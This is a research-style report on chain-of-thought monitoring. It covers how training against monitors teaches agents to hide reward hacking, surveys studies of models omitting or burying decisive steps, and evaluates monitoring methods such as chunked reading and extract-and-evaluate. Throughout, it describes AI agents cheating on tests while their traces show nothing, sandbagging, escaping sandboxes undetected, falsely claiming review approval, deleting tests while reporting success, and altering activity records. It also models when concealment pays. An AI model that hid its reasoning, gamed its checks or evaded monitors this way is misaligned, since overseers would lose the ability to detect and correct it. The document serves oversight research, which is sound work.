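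The reward is also the same whether the monitor passed the attempt because the agent left out the sentence about Norway, buried it or excused it. A longer trace helps the agent only if the monitor is more likely to miss the step in it. Suppose the monitor catches a written step in 90% of short traces and 60% of long ones. The average reward for cheating is then 0.1 with a short trace and 0.4 with a long one. But if the agent can cheat without writing the step, and the monitor catches only 5% of those cases, the average reward is 0.95. Training against a monitor should therefore favour leaving the step out wherever the model can do so, and favour burying it mainly when the model has to work out the cheating in writing.

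Even when the reward depends only on results, training changes the trace, because it reinforces whatever text came before a success. But openly admitting to a cheat doesn't reduce the reward, so the model has no particular incentive to hide it. Traces may get longer simply because longer reasoning solves more hard problems. That can bury a decisive step by accident, but it should lengthen honest traces too. An overseer who suspects that training against the monitor is making traces longer can compare the lengths of cheating and honest traces on the same tasks, before and after the monitor's verdict became part of the reward.

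### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues ran this experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). As in OpenAI's other coding tasks, the agent earned a reward for making failing tests pass. But the researchers deliberately left it able to edit the tests, though the prompt told it not to. A program counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's edits to the tests. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the trace, not the agent's actions.

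When the monitor wasn't part of the reward, the agent cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about the cheating in its traces. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained a second agent that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag the trace. Early in training, this agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated no more often. With heavier training, it still solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first agent, but it kept cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor's catch rate fell to nearly zero. Without the program that checked for edited tests, a developer might have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

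The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, the first agent often ran out of tries because it cheated so openly. The agent trained against the monitor could always get a solution accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a rapidly growing share of its accepted solutions were cheats.

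In these hidden cases, Baker and colleagues describe traces that look harmless and contain no reasoning about the cheating. They don't attribute the monitor's failure to longer text. In their example, the agent considers a few strategies, mentions some files it wants to check, and then changes a test so that it passes trivially. Reading the trace more carefully would not reveal the decisive step, because the trace doesn't contain it. A monitor that also read the agent's actions could have seen the edit, and Baker and colleagues note that such simple hacks were possible only because their monitor did not read the actions. They expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in the trace.

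Google has seen a similar shift towards silent reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the trace and was not part of any production model, the share of reward hacks the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent, up from 11, and 80 were still visible in the trace. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

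A small amount of training pressure on traces may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training several models and found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the trace out of the reward and using it only for monitoring. They call the drawback a monitorability tax, because the developer may have to accept a slightly less capable model or more expensive reasoning. If the trace contains things users shouldn't see, a separate model can write a summary for them, so the developer doesn't have to train the trace itself to be presentable.

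### When a penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives the conditions under which a penalty has this effect. It defines concealed cheating as any cheating that the monitor catches less often than open cheating, so burying a step in the reasoning and leaving it out both count if they lower the catch rate.

In Hochberg's model, completing a task earns 1. Honest work costs e, cheating costs k, and concealing the cheating costs a further c. The agent may not know whether a task has an honest solution, and w is the probability it gives to the task being impossible. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing and costs nothing, because the agent gives up. The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a cheat, which it does with probability dₒ for open cheating and dₖ for concealed cheating. The average payoffs are:

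Honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e)

Open cheating: 1 − dₒ − k

Concealed cheating: 1 − dₖ − c − k

Concealed cheating earns more reward on average than open cheating when dₒ − dₖ > c, which means that concealment reduces the chance of losing the reward by more than it otherwise lowers the expected reward. Concealed cheating replaces open cheating if it also earns more than honest work.

Suppose e = 0.3 and k = c = 0.05, and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating.

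| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty, task surely solvable | Penalty, task surely impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.70 if solvable, 0 if not | 0.70 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. With it, the agent works honestly on tasks it knows it can solve and conceals its cheating on tasks it knows it can't. When it is unsure, it switches to concealed cheating once it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above about 29%. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating before giving up on an impossible task earned more reward.

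If a fifth of the tasks are impossible and the agent can tell which, the penalty reduces cheating from 100% of tasks to 20%. But the share of tasks the monitor flags falls from 90% to 8%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Hochberg suggests running a second, independent monitor that plays no part in training. If it caught 80% of concealed cheating, it would flag 16% of tasks, and the difference between the two monitors would reveal that something was still wrong. This works only if the second monitor doesn't share the first one's weaknesses and the developer has measured both monitors' error rates.

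Concealed cheating may also take a while to appear. In the model, the time it takes to overtake open cheating grows with the logarithm of the initial ratio of open to concealed cheating. If open cheating is 10,000 times as common at the start, overtaking it takes only twice as long as if it were 100 times as common. A penalty that seems to work early in training may therefore fail later, as happened in OpenAI's experiment.

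A developer could also penalize the agent for each flag. In the invented example, with a 1% false-alarm rate, a penalty of about 1.3 times the reward would make giving up better for the agent than concealed cheating. In Hochberg's own example, the penalty has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

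Large penalties have worked in practice, at least in short runs. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and subtracted a multiple of a detector's 0-to-1 suspicion score from the reward for passing the visible tests. When they multiplied the score by 10, the cheating rate fell to 1.5%. At a multiple of 1 it was 30–39%, because a detected cheat could still get a higher reward than an honest failure. This cheating was open, so it doesn't show concealment. With a cruder detector based on word frequencies, however, the model learned to evade the penalty by changing its wording. The main runs lasted only 120 steps, which may be too few for a rare form of concealment to spread.

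Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalised coding models for internal signs of deception. The warning sign was passing the visible test much more often than the full set. Heavier penalties generally went with better behaviour. The gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the largest one. But a low suspicion score was poor evidence that a particular model was honest, since 75 of the 119 runs with the lowest scores had a gap of more than 10 points.

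The conditions are exact only in Hochberg's model, and nobody has measured the costs and beliefs they depend on in a real training run. But impossible tasks do occur. Hochberg cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents worked on a benchmark of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

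### Taking away the reward for cheating

A developer can avoid the problem by making sure cheating gets no reward, whether or not a monitor catches it. For the shipping agent, this could mean making the test files read-only and scoring the function on parcels that the agent never sees. In the example above, open cheating would then get a reward of −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.10, so concealment would only lower the reward. Honest work gets at least 0 on every task. Hochberg notes that attempts to cheat may decline slowly, because a failed attempt lowers the reward so little.

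This also makes it workable to leave the trace out of the reward. According to Hochberg, OpenAI lets attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their rewards, to avoid teaching models to hide. Unless the developer fixes the task, the agent keeps earning rewards for cheating too. Even fixing tasks slightly encourages concealment if the developer fixes only the flaws that the monitor reveals, because the agent can still earn rewards by exploiting the others. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

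Hochberg's other remedy is to reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible, and to check some of the reports so that it can't earn the reward by giving up on everything. Suppose a correct report in the example earns 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from concealed cheating on a task the agent is sure is impossible. The developer would then need to check about 23% of reports. Checking half would make reporting too risky when the agent is unsure, and the agent would still conceal its cheating on tasks it thought 29–67% likely to be impossible. Checking only a tenth would lead it to abandon some tasks that it thought it had a 79% chance of being able to solve. The right share again depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which the developer doesn't know.

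Timing may also matter. Hochberg simulated a single network learning all the tasks together, and introduced the reward for reports and the penalty at the same time. In about half of the runs with the simplest training method, and in every run with Adam, a widely used method, reports had not replaced concealed cheating by the end. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. OpenAI has said it is expanding its graders to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

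### Rewards that depend only on results

Leaving the monitor out of the reward doesn't guarantee an informative trace. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the task. In one task the model had to keep within a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another it had to compare two answers that people had liked equally, but it earned the most reward by favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third it had to write correct code, but it earned a reward only if the code passed some tests and failed others. Control models received rewards that matched the instructions.

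By the end, the models with faulty rewards violated the task's intent in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A GPT-5.6 monitor that read the task and the trace, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the violations. The average monitorability score, a version of g-mean², was 0.13, and no combination of model and task scored above 0.31.

On the word-limit task, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, while the answers ran up to three times over it. A monitor that read the answers could have caught this by counting words. The models didn't need to write a plan for breaking the limit, because training had directly strengthened the habit of exceeding it.

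On the coding task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code" in some training runs but not in others that differed only in their random starting point. The traces that stayed long often included a draft of the solution, which gave the monitor something to check, so it caught more of those violations. Silence and brevity were at least as common here as long, plausible text, which counts against the idea that such text is the default result of training on a faulty reward. Length alone didn't make traces informative. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly longer traces than gpt-oss-120b (250 words against 236) but scored lower (0.15 against 0.37). The larger model's traces listed more topics for the answer to cover, which hinted that the answer would be long.

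These rewards were more perverse than most real mistakes. In the coding task, fully correct code received no reward, whereas weak tests would normally accept correct code along with some cheats.

Rewarding results alone has two other effects. The first is language drift, which leads towards coded steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that such training places no limit on how far a trace can drift into odd or seemingly nonsensical language, and finds in experiments that drift appears when the model has to learn new kinds of reasoning. The second is rationalisation, which is closer to buried steps because the models Howe and Carroll observed learned to argue for forbidden choices, even though no monitor's verdict affected their reward.

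### Training that made traces easier to monitor

Ordinary training can also make traces easier to monitor, even when that isn't the goal. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Within the first 300 steps, the monitorability score on tests with planted hints rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they compare each model's best point with its start. Over the next 500 steps, the change from that peak ranged from a loss of 0.04 with mathematics to a gain of 0.09 with the full mixture.

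Instruction-following tasks improved monitorability most consistently. When the researchers trained the two models on a mixture without such tasks, the peak scores were 0.54 and 0.42. When they then trained the models on those tasks alone, the peak scores were 0.64 and 0.57. But training on science made one model harder to monitor on questions about code.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. This makes the result less reassuring, because the hints were in the prompt. A model that pays closer attention to the prompt may mention them more often without becoming more open about cheating that it learned in training. Yan and Hewitt's models had no such hint to repeat, and they learned from their rewards to do something other than the task.

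Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make their traces more informative without knowing what was wrong with the reward. They showed another model examples of high- and low-reward answers from the first training run and had it guess what the reward favoured. In a second run, they added the best guess to half of the prompts when generating traces, but trained the model to produce those traces without the guess. The monitor's catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, as traces began to include statements like "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still broke the task's intent in 79% of answers, so the method helps the overseer discover a faulty reward but doesn't correct the behaviour. The method also raised false alarms, especially on the task of comparing answers.

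The reward for informative reasoning in *Monitorability Is Trainable* has a similar advantage: it doesn't require a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for evading one.

Training a model to hide harmful reasoning can also fail. Hochberg describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to evade either of two monitors alone, but when it was trained against both at once, reasoning no longer helped it escape detection.

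### Models that need to write less

Changes in how developers build models could weaken monitoring even if developers keep every monitor out of the reward. In an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues tracked two abilities that could make a trace less useful. One is reasoning without a trace, which improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with better text prediction. The other is controllability, which reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

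The result on controllability complicates OpenAI's March 2026 finding that controllability fell with longer reasoning and more training after the initial stage. Both can be true if the effect of the later training depends on what it rewards. The evidence on unwritten reasoning is more consistent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results that link better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

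In Hochberg's model, an AI that reasons better without writing loses less by leaving a step out. Suppose a complicated cheat loses 0.6 of its value when the AI can't write out the plan, and the monitor catches 10% of unwritten cheats. With k still at 0.05, leaving the step out yields 0.25, less than the 0.50 from a written step that the monitor misses 60% of the time. If a better base model reduces the loss to 0.2, leaving the step out yields 0.65 and becomes the better choice. Pressure from a monitor would then produce fewer buried steps and more missing ones, which no way of reading the trace can recover.

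## Can current models do this, and has it been seen in real use?

Experiments that tell a model to hide something show whether it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Records of ordinary use can show whether it does so unprompted, but only in the cases somebody noticed. There is more evidence on ability, partly because it is easier to test. Researchers know exactly what to look for when they have told the model what to leave out of its trace.

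### Leaving something out when told to

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier reasoning models mostly failed to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, although they readily followed similar instructions about their final answers.

By December, models had become better at controlling what their reasoning includes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes trends in the institute's pre-release tests. In one test, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

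The result makes sense because a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip. Suppose a model is trying to keep a subject out of its reasoning but has an independent 2% chance of mentioning it in each 500-word passage. In a 6,000-word trace, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. In a 30,000-word trace, it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Real slips are probably not independent, since a model that has mentioned a subject once may return to it.

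The extra slips in longer traces help an overseer less than they seem to. In ordinary use, a monitor has no information about what the model is leaving out, and a single slip in 30,000 words is itself hard to find. If the monitor catches 90% of the shorter traces that contain a slip but only 30% of the longer ones that do, it catches about 19% of all shorter traces and 21% of all longer ones, so almost all the benefit of the extra slips is lost.

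AISI's test also measures omission, but a model can bury a step without omitting anything, by surrounding it with plausible text. Such text is much closer to what models normally write, so a model that is bad at omitting steps could still be good at burying them.

Leaving a step out of the written reasoning may still be the bigger risk when the step takes little thought, such as special-casing a test, because GPT-6 Astra can work out a lot without writing anything down.

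### Does controllability predict monitorability?

Researchers measure controllability because deliberate evasion is hard to measure directly. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) examined whether models with more control over their traces are harder to monitor. They gave 12 models eight kinds of instruction about their reasoning. Two told the model to leave out either a particular word or the first person, and six told it to add something to every sentence or change its style, for example by writing in Spanish or in capitals. They then compared each model's compliance against its scores on six of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests.

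The clearest pattern came from physics questions where the monitor had to identify which theorems the model had used. Models that were better at following instructions to leave out a word or avoid the first person tended to be less monitorable (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while those better at the other six instructions tended to be more monitorable (0.29 to 0.74). Most of the other tests showed weaker or mixed relationships, and on a test about moral judgments all eight correlations were positive.

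This is weak evidence in either direction. With 12 models, a correlation of this kind has to exceed about 0.59 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither of the negative ones does. Nearly all the models also scored very high or very low on several of the tests, so small errors could change the models' order. Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as purely descriptive.

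Still, the results are a good reason not to combine all the instructions into one controllability score. Models that were good at leaving things out were, if anything, slightly worse at following the other instructions. A model's overall score could therefore rise because it had learned to reason in capitals, and an overseer would learn very little about concealment from that increase.

Low scores may also understate how well models can conceal their reasoning. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B nearly always began their reasoning with "Okay", even when the instructions ruled that out. When the researchers blocked the usual openings, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo, so these openings caused part of the low compliance. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model can add misleading text later in its trace without changing how it begins.

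They also cite a study by Haskins and colleagues in which controllability did predict concealment. After training on documents about monitoring, models with more control over their traces were more likely to obscure their reasoning. Several kinds of control predicted this, but the ability to switch between capitals and lower case did not.

### When the model has to write the step down

The experiments with hinted questions are closer to ordinary behaviour because nobody tells the model to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often hid their use of simple hints but worked through complex ones openly. Dhoot and Hao later found the same pattern across six model families.

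In the follow-up, the models that followed simple hints most often weren't necessarily the ones that hid the hints' influence most. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily influenced but concealed the influence only moderately often, while GPT-5.5 concealed it the most despite being only moderately easy to influence. An overseer therefore has to measure susceptibility to hints and concealment separately.

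Nearly every model could decode nearly every complex hint when allowed to write out its working, but most would have had to reveal that they were using the hints. This is encouraging for monitoring harmful tasks that require long reasoning. It is weaker evidence about whether a monitor would notice a decisive step buried in that reasoning, because the model that judged the traces had the hint and information about what decoding it would look like.

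METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reached a similar conclusion by having a person play the model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic and got past its existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

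That conclusion assumes a model would have to plan in writing and that a monitor would recognise the plan. The results on unwritten reasoning weaken the first assumption, and the results on long transcripts weaken the second.

AISI has also tested monitors that see only actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

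The monitor in that test did not read the reasoning, so the test can't show whether reading it would have helped. It does show that if the evidence is missing from the reasoning, an overseer can't rely on finding it in the model's actions.

### Rationalisation on ordinary questions

Models sometimes defend a wrong answer even when the prompt contains no hint and no reason to deceive. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no.

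The researchers then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model again answered no, this time arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places so far apart. It answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, and the problem is obvious only when the two are compared. A monitor that read only one trace would have to recognize the bad argument without seeing the better one the model had just used.

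Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the rate of this behaviour ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates exclude milder inconsistencies, because a pair counted only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, and if its wrong answers matched a wider bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

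Some of the pairs may reflect unreliable memory instead of rationalisation. For example, a change of wording might lead a model to recall a different release date for a film and then reason correctly from the wrong date. But for the typical model, about 18% of the inconsistent pairs involved a change of argument without a biased change in the facts, which unreliable memory can't explain.

Longer traces were no more likely to contain this kind of rationalisation (the correlation was 0.009). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, rationalising slightly more often with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. With the smaller budget, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, whereas with the larger one it sometimes kept going until it had invented a reason to say yes or no. Nothing suggests that the model used the extra text to hide anything, but it still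 produced a longer and more convincing argument for an answer it had no basis for.

Arcuschin and colleagues found something closer to a hidden step in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one example, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every remaining case. The solution contains no such examination, although its final answer is correct. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. Models with extended thinking took fewer of these shortcuts than their counterparts without it.

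These models are now old, and the questions came from researchers rather than users. The study shows that ordinary prompts can produce rationalisation, but its rates are not estimates for the agents companies use today.

### Coding agents in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for analysing agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria. One behaviour it looked for was monitor evasion, which the study defines as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

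The study found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 95 of 4,990. "Severe" meant that the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the rate was 0.0%, which means at most one case. The often-quoted figure of about 2% applies only to the public SWE-chat sessions. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1%.

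This kind of evasion is different from hiding a step in a trace. In the cases that Zhang describes, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Some disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't, so their traces contained the evidence.

In an example from the study's other category, overselling success, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one that was failing, but its final summary listed the tests as converted. In its reasoning, the agent had written that it had removed the test but that most of the core functionality was intact. Someone who read only the summary would have missed the deletion, but a monitor that read the reasoning could have found it, provided that it didn't accept the reassurance in the same sentence.

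A model's own account of its behaviour is often unreliable in other settings too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Two months earlier, Taylor, an AISI researcher expressing a personal view, had written that people could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour by monitoring the chain of thought or because the model admitted it. The July results make admissions look less dependable.

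### Signs that models react to monitoring

Several recent models show signs of recognising that they may be watched. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so a test that finds no hidden steps is weaker evidence that the model hides none in ordinary use.

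OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If models were padding their traces to hide something, we would expect them to write more, so missing steps look like a more immediate problem than padding. The shorter traces could still be a form of concealment, since they may leave out the decisive step.

In serious incidents so far, reasoning traces have usually remained informative. Rein (2026), writing for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Models in recent incidents, including the hacking of other companies, left a lot of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other records. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped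 the run 2.5 hours after that.

OpenAI has also reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much less monitorable than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind reports a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon, so the reasoning may reveal less in future incidents.

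### Why the lack of reported cases is weak evidence

None of these studies and incident reports describes a model lengthening its reasoning to hide a step. This suggests that the behaviour is uncommon, but not very strongly, because successful concealment would leave few cases to report. The incidents Rein discusses were all discovered, so they can't show how well models concealed misbehaviour that nobody found.

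The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there were none. Suppose there had been ten traces in which a model hid a decisive step, and each had a 10% chance that someone would find and recognise it. The chance that nobody would have reported any of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 100% if there were no such traces. Hearing of no cases should therefore raise an overseer's odds that there were none, rather than ten, by a factor of only about three.

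The methods for counting misbehaviour have similar gaps. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Zhang's judge was designed to avoid false alarms in the severe category, which probably made it miss more real cases. It also had to read whole transcripts, so it may have overlooked some steps an ordinary monitor would miss.

A reviewer who finds a buried step may not be able to tell whether the model hid it deliberately. A model that cheats could produce 30,000 words because it spent a long time trying to solve the problem honestly. To show that it added text to hide the step, the reviewer would need either a written plan to do so or a comparison with many runs of the same task in which the model had nothing to hide or believed that nobody was watching. Developers rarely have either kind of evidence for ordinary use.

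A better argument that deliberate padding is still rare is that current models often write down their plans, and early attempts at a new kind of deception would probably be clumsy. If models were regularly padding their traces on purpose, the plan would probably have appeared in some of them, and a reviewer would need to find it only once. This argument doesn't apply to padding learned from training rewards, because there would be no plan to find.

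## Which ways of reading recover a buried step?

The remedy for a buried step depends on why the monitor missed it, whether the step was buried by accident, through training or on purpose. If the step would otherwise go unread, a monitor that costs less to run can read it. If the monitor read the step but barely reacted, giving it less text at a time may help. If the monitor passed the step because of an accompanying excuse, the overseer has to separate the step from the excuse or check the excuse against the facts.

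### Scoring a trace in pieces

In chunked reading, the monitor scores each piece of a trace separately, and the developer usually keeps the highest score. The sentence about Norway makes up 0.3% of the 6,000-word shipping trace but 4% of a 500-word piece, so there is much less text to outweigh it.

A small 2026 experiment tried this on 553 agent transcripts that METR had collected. In 293 the agent was honest, and in 260 it sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could. The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in pieces of 20 consecutive messages. A score of 50 counted as a flag.

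| What the agent did | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunked reading caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the task | About 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | A small share |
| Reasoned about things the task didn't need | None of 53 |
| Gave up with resources left | None of 17 |

Chunked reading did worse than whole-transcript reading on only one transcript. It also raised no false alarms, although these tend to accumulate when a monitor judges many pieces. Zero in 293 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. This monitor also gave nearly all its scores close to 0 or 100, and one that gave more intermediate scores might raise more false alarms.

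The gains probably come from reducing dilution. GPT-4.1 mini had found every planted fact in OpenAI's retrieval tests, in inputs of up to a million tokens, yet it missed misbehaviour in transcripts of no more than 150,000 tokens. The experimenters suspect that chunking helped most where the evidence was in one stretch of the transcript, but they didn't measure this.

The two types of behaviour that both monitors completely missed make up 70 of the 260 bad transcripts. The monitor scored them near 0 even when it read them in pieces, so the surrounding text was not the main problem. Giving up was also the only misbehaviour in the set that no prompt had asked for. An agent that gives up leaves something undone, which may be hard to see in any one piece.

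The experiment was part of a 30-hour project and used one monitor, one piece size and mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent. The type with the largest gain is the least worrying, because the agent's prompt included an instruction to leave part of the work for the user to learn from.

A monitor that reads a trace in chunks reads little more text than one that reads it in a single pass, unless the instructions are long. Repeating 500 words of instructions with every 500-word chunk doubles the amount it reads. If the chunks overlap, so that each 500-word chunk repeats the last 100 words of the one before, the monitor reads about 25% more, and any passage of up to 100 words appears whole in at least one chunk.

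Overlap between pieces can't connect passages that are far apart. Suppose the user tells the agent at the start not to change the rate table, and the agent changes it 5,000 words later. Each piece looks fine by itself. Repeating the user's instructions with every piece would solve this case, but not one where the agent discovered the relevant fact halfway through.

In one test by Pramod and colleagues, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. A monitor that judged each of the agent's messages alone caught 78.4% of the harmful runs, and one that judged the same messages with the whole history caught 94.3%, both with false-alarm rates of at most 10%. The first monitor missed nearly four times as many harmful runs. Judging a piece of 20 messages would lose less context than judging a single message, but it would still lose some.

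### Selecting passages and judging them separately

Another approach splits the monitoring between two models. Arike and colleagues (2026) call this extract-and-evaluate in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* The extractor reads all the reasoning and actions and copies out excerpts that look suspicious, without scoring them. The evaluator sees only those excerpts and a description of the task, and scores the excerpts. For the shipping trace, it might see the sentence about Norway, the line of code and the request to repair the function.

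The researchers tested this on agents instructed to carry out a harmful side task alongside their main one. On a set of single-step coding problems, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, extract-and-evaluate caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the subtler side tasks, the gain was 19.9 points.

Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator raised the overall gain to 31.5 points. Some of that must come from the stronger judge, but giving it only excerpts keeps the cost low. Suppose the extractor reduces an 8,000-token trace to 400 tokens, and the larger model costs five times as much per token as the extractor. The second stage then adds 25% to the cost of reading the trace, whereas giving the larger model the whole trace would cost five times as much as the extractor's reading.

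Arike and colleagues also compared monitors that saw only the actions, only the reasoning, or both, using three sets of tasks. Extract-and-evaluate worked best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and task set, and showing the monitor everything worked best in the other. Showing only the actions was never best and was worst in five, so monitors usually benefited from the reasoning when it was filtered first.

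The researchers read some of the transcripts to find out why less information helped. The agents were often open about the side task and sometimes quoted it. The monitors detected the step but excused it because they took this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the task, even though they had the user's real instructions. An evaluator with only a few excerpts was usually better at noticing that the agent's behaviour didn't match its instructions, even when the excerpts included some of the agent's rationalisations.

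Their results also help explain why longer reasoning sometimes helps monitors and sometimes hurts them. On the subtle coding tasks, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 61.7% of sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, but only 20.0% with it, when the transcripts were about ten times as long. With the best filtering for each, however, reasoning models were easier to monitor in all four comparisons. The long traces contained more useful evidence, but the monitors needed filtering to use it.

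Extraction fails if the first model, the extractor, doesn't select the step, and a better evaluator can't correct that. If the extractor selects the step 90% of the time and the evaluator then detects it 90% of the time, the pair catches 81%. To beat a single monitor that catches 60%, the same evaluator needs an extractor that succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. In SHADE-Arena, a set of longer tasks, the extractor quite often classified the side task as harmless, or generated a justification for it, and left out the most suspicious passages.

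Excerpts could also cause false alarms by omitting context that explains a remark. An honest agent might write that it will temporarily return 14.50 to see whether the test runs, and then 1,000 words later delete that line. If the extractor copies only the first remark, the evaluator may think the agent cheated.

The extractor reads the whole trace, so it can bring together passages that chunked reading would separate. In the split-request test by Pramod and colleagues, a version of extract-and-evaluate caught 93.2% of harmful runs, almost as many as the monitor with the whole history. It was also somewhat more likely to raise its first flag after the agent had committed to something harmful but before the agent had finished (50% of runs against 43%). But it needed two model calls for every message from the agent. It could also miss evidence made up of many individually harmless remarks,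 because no single remark would look worth copying.

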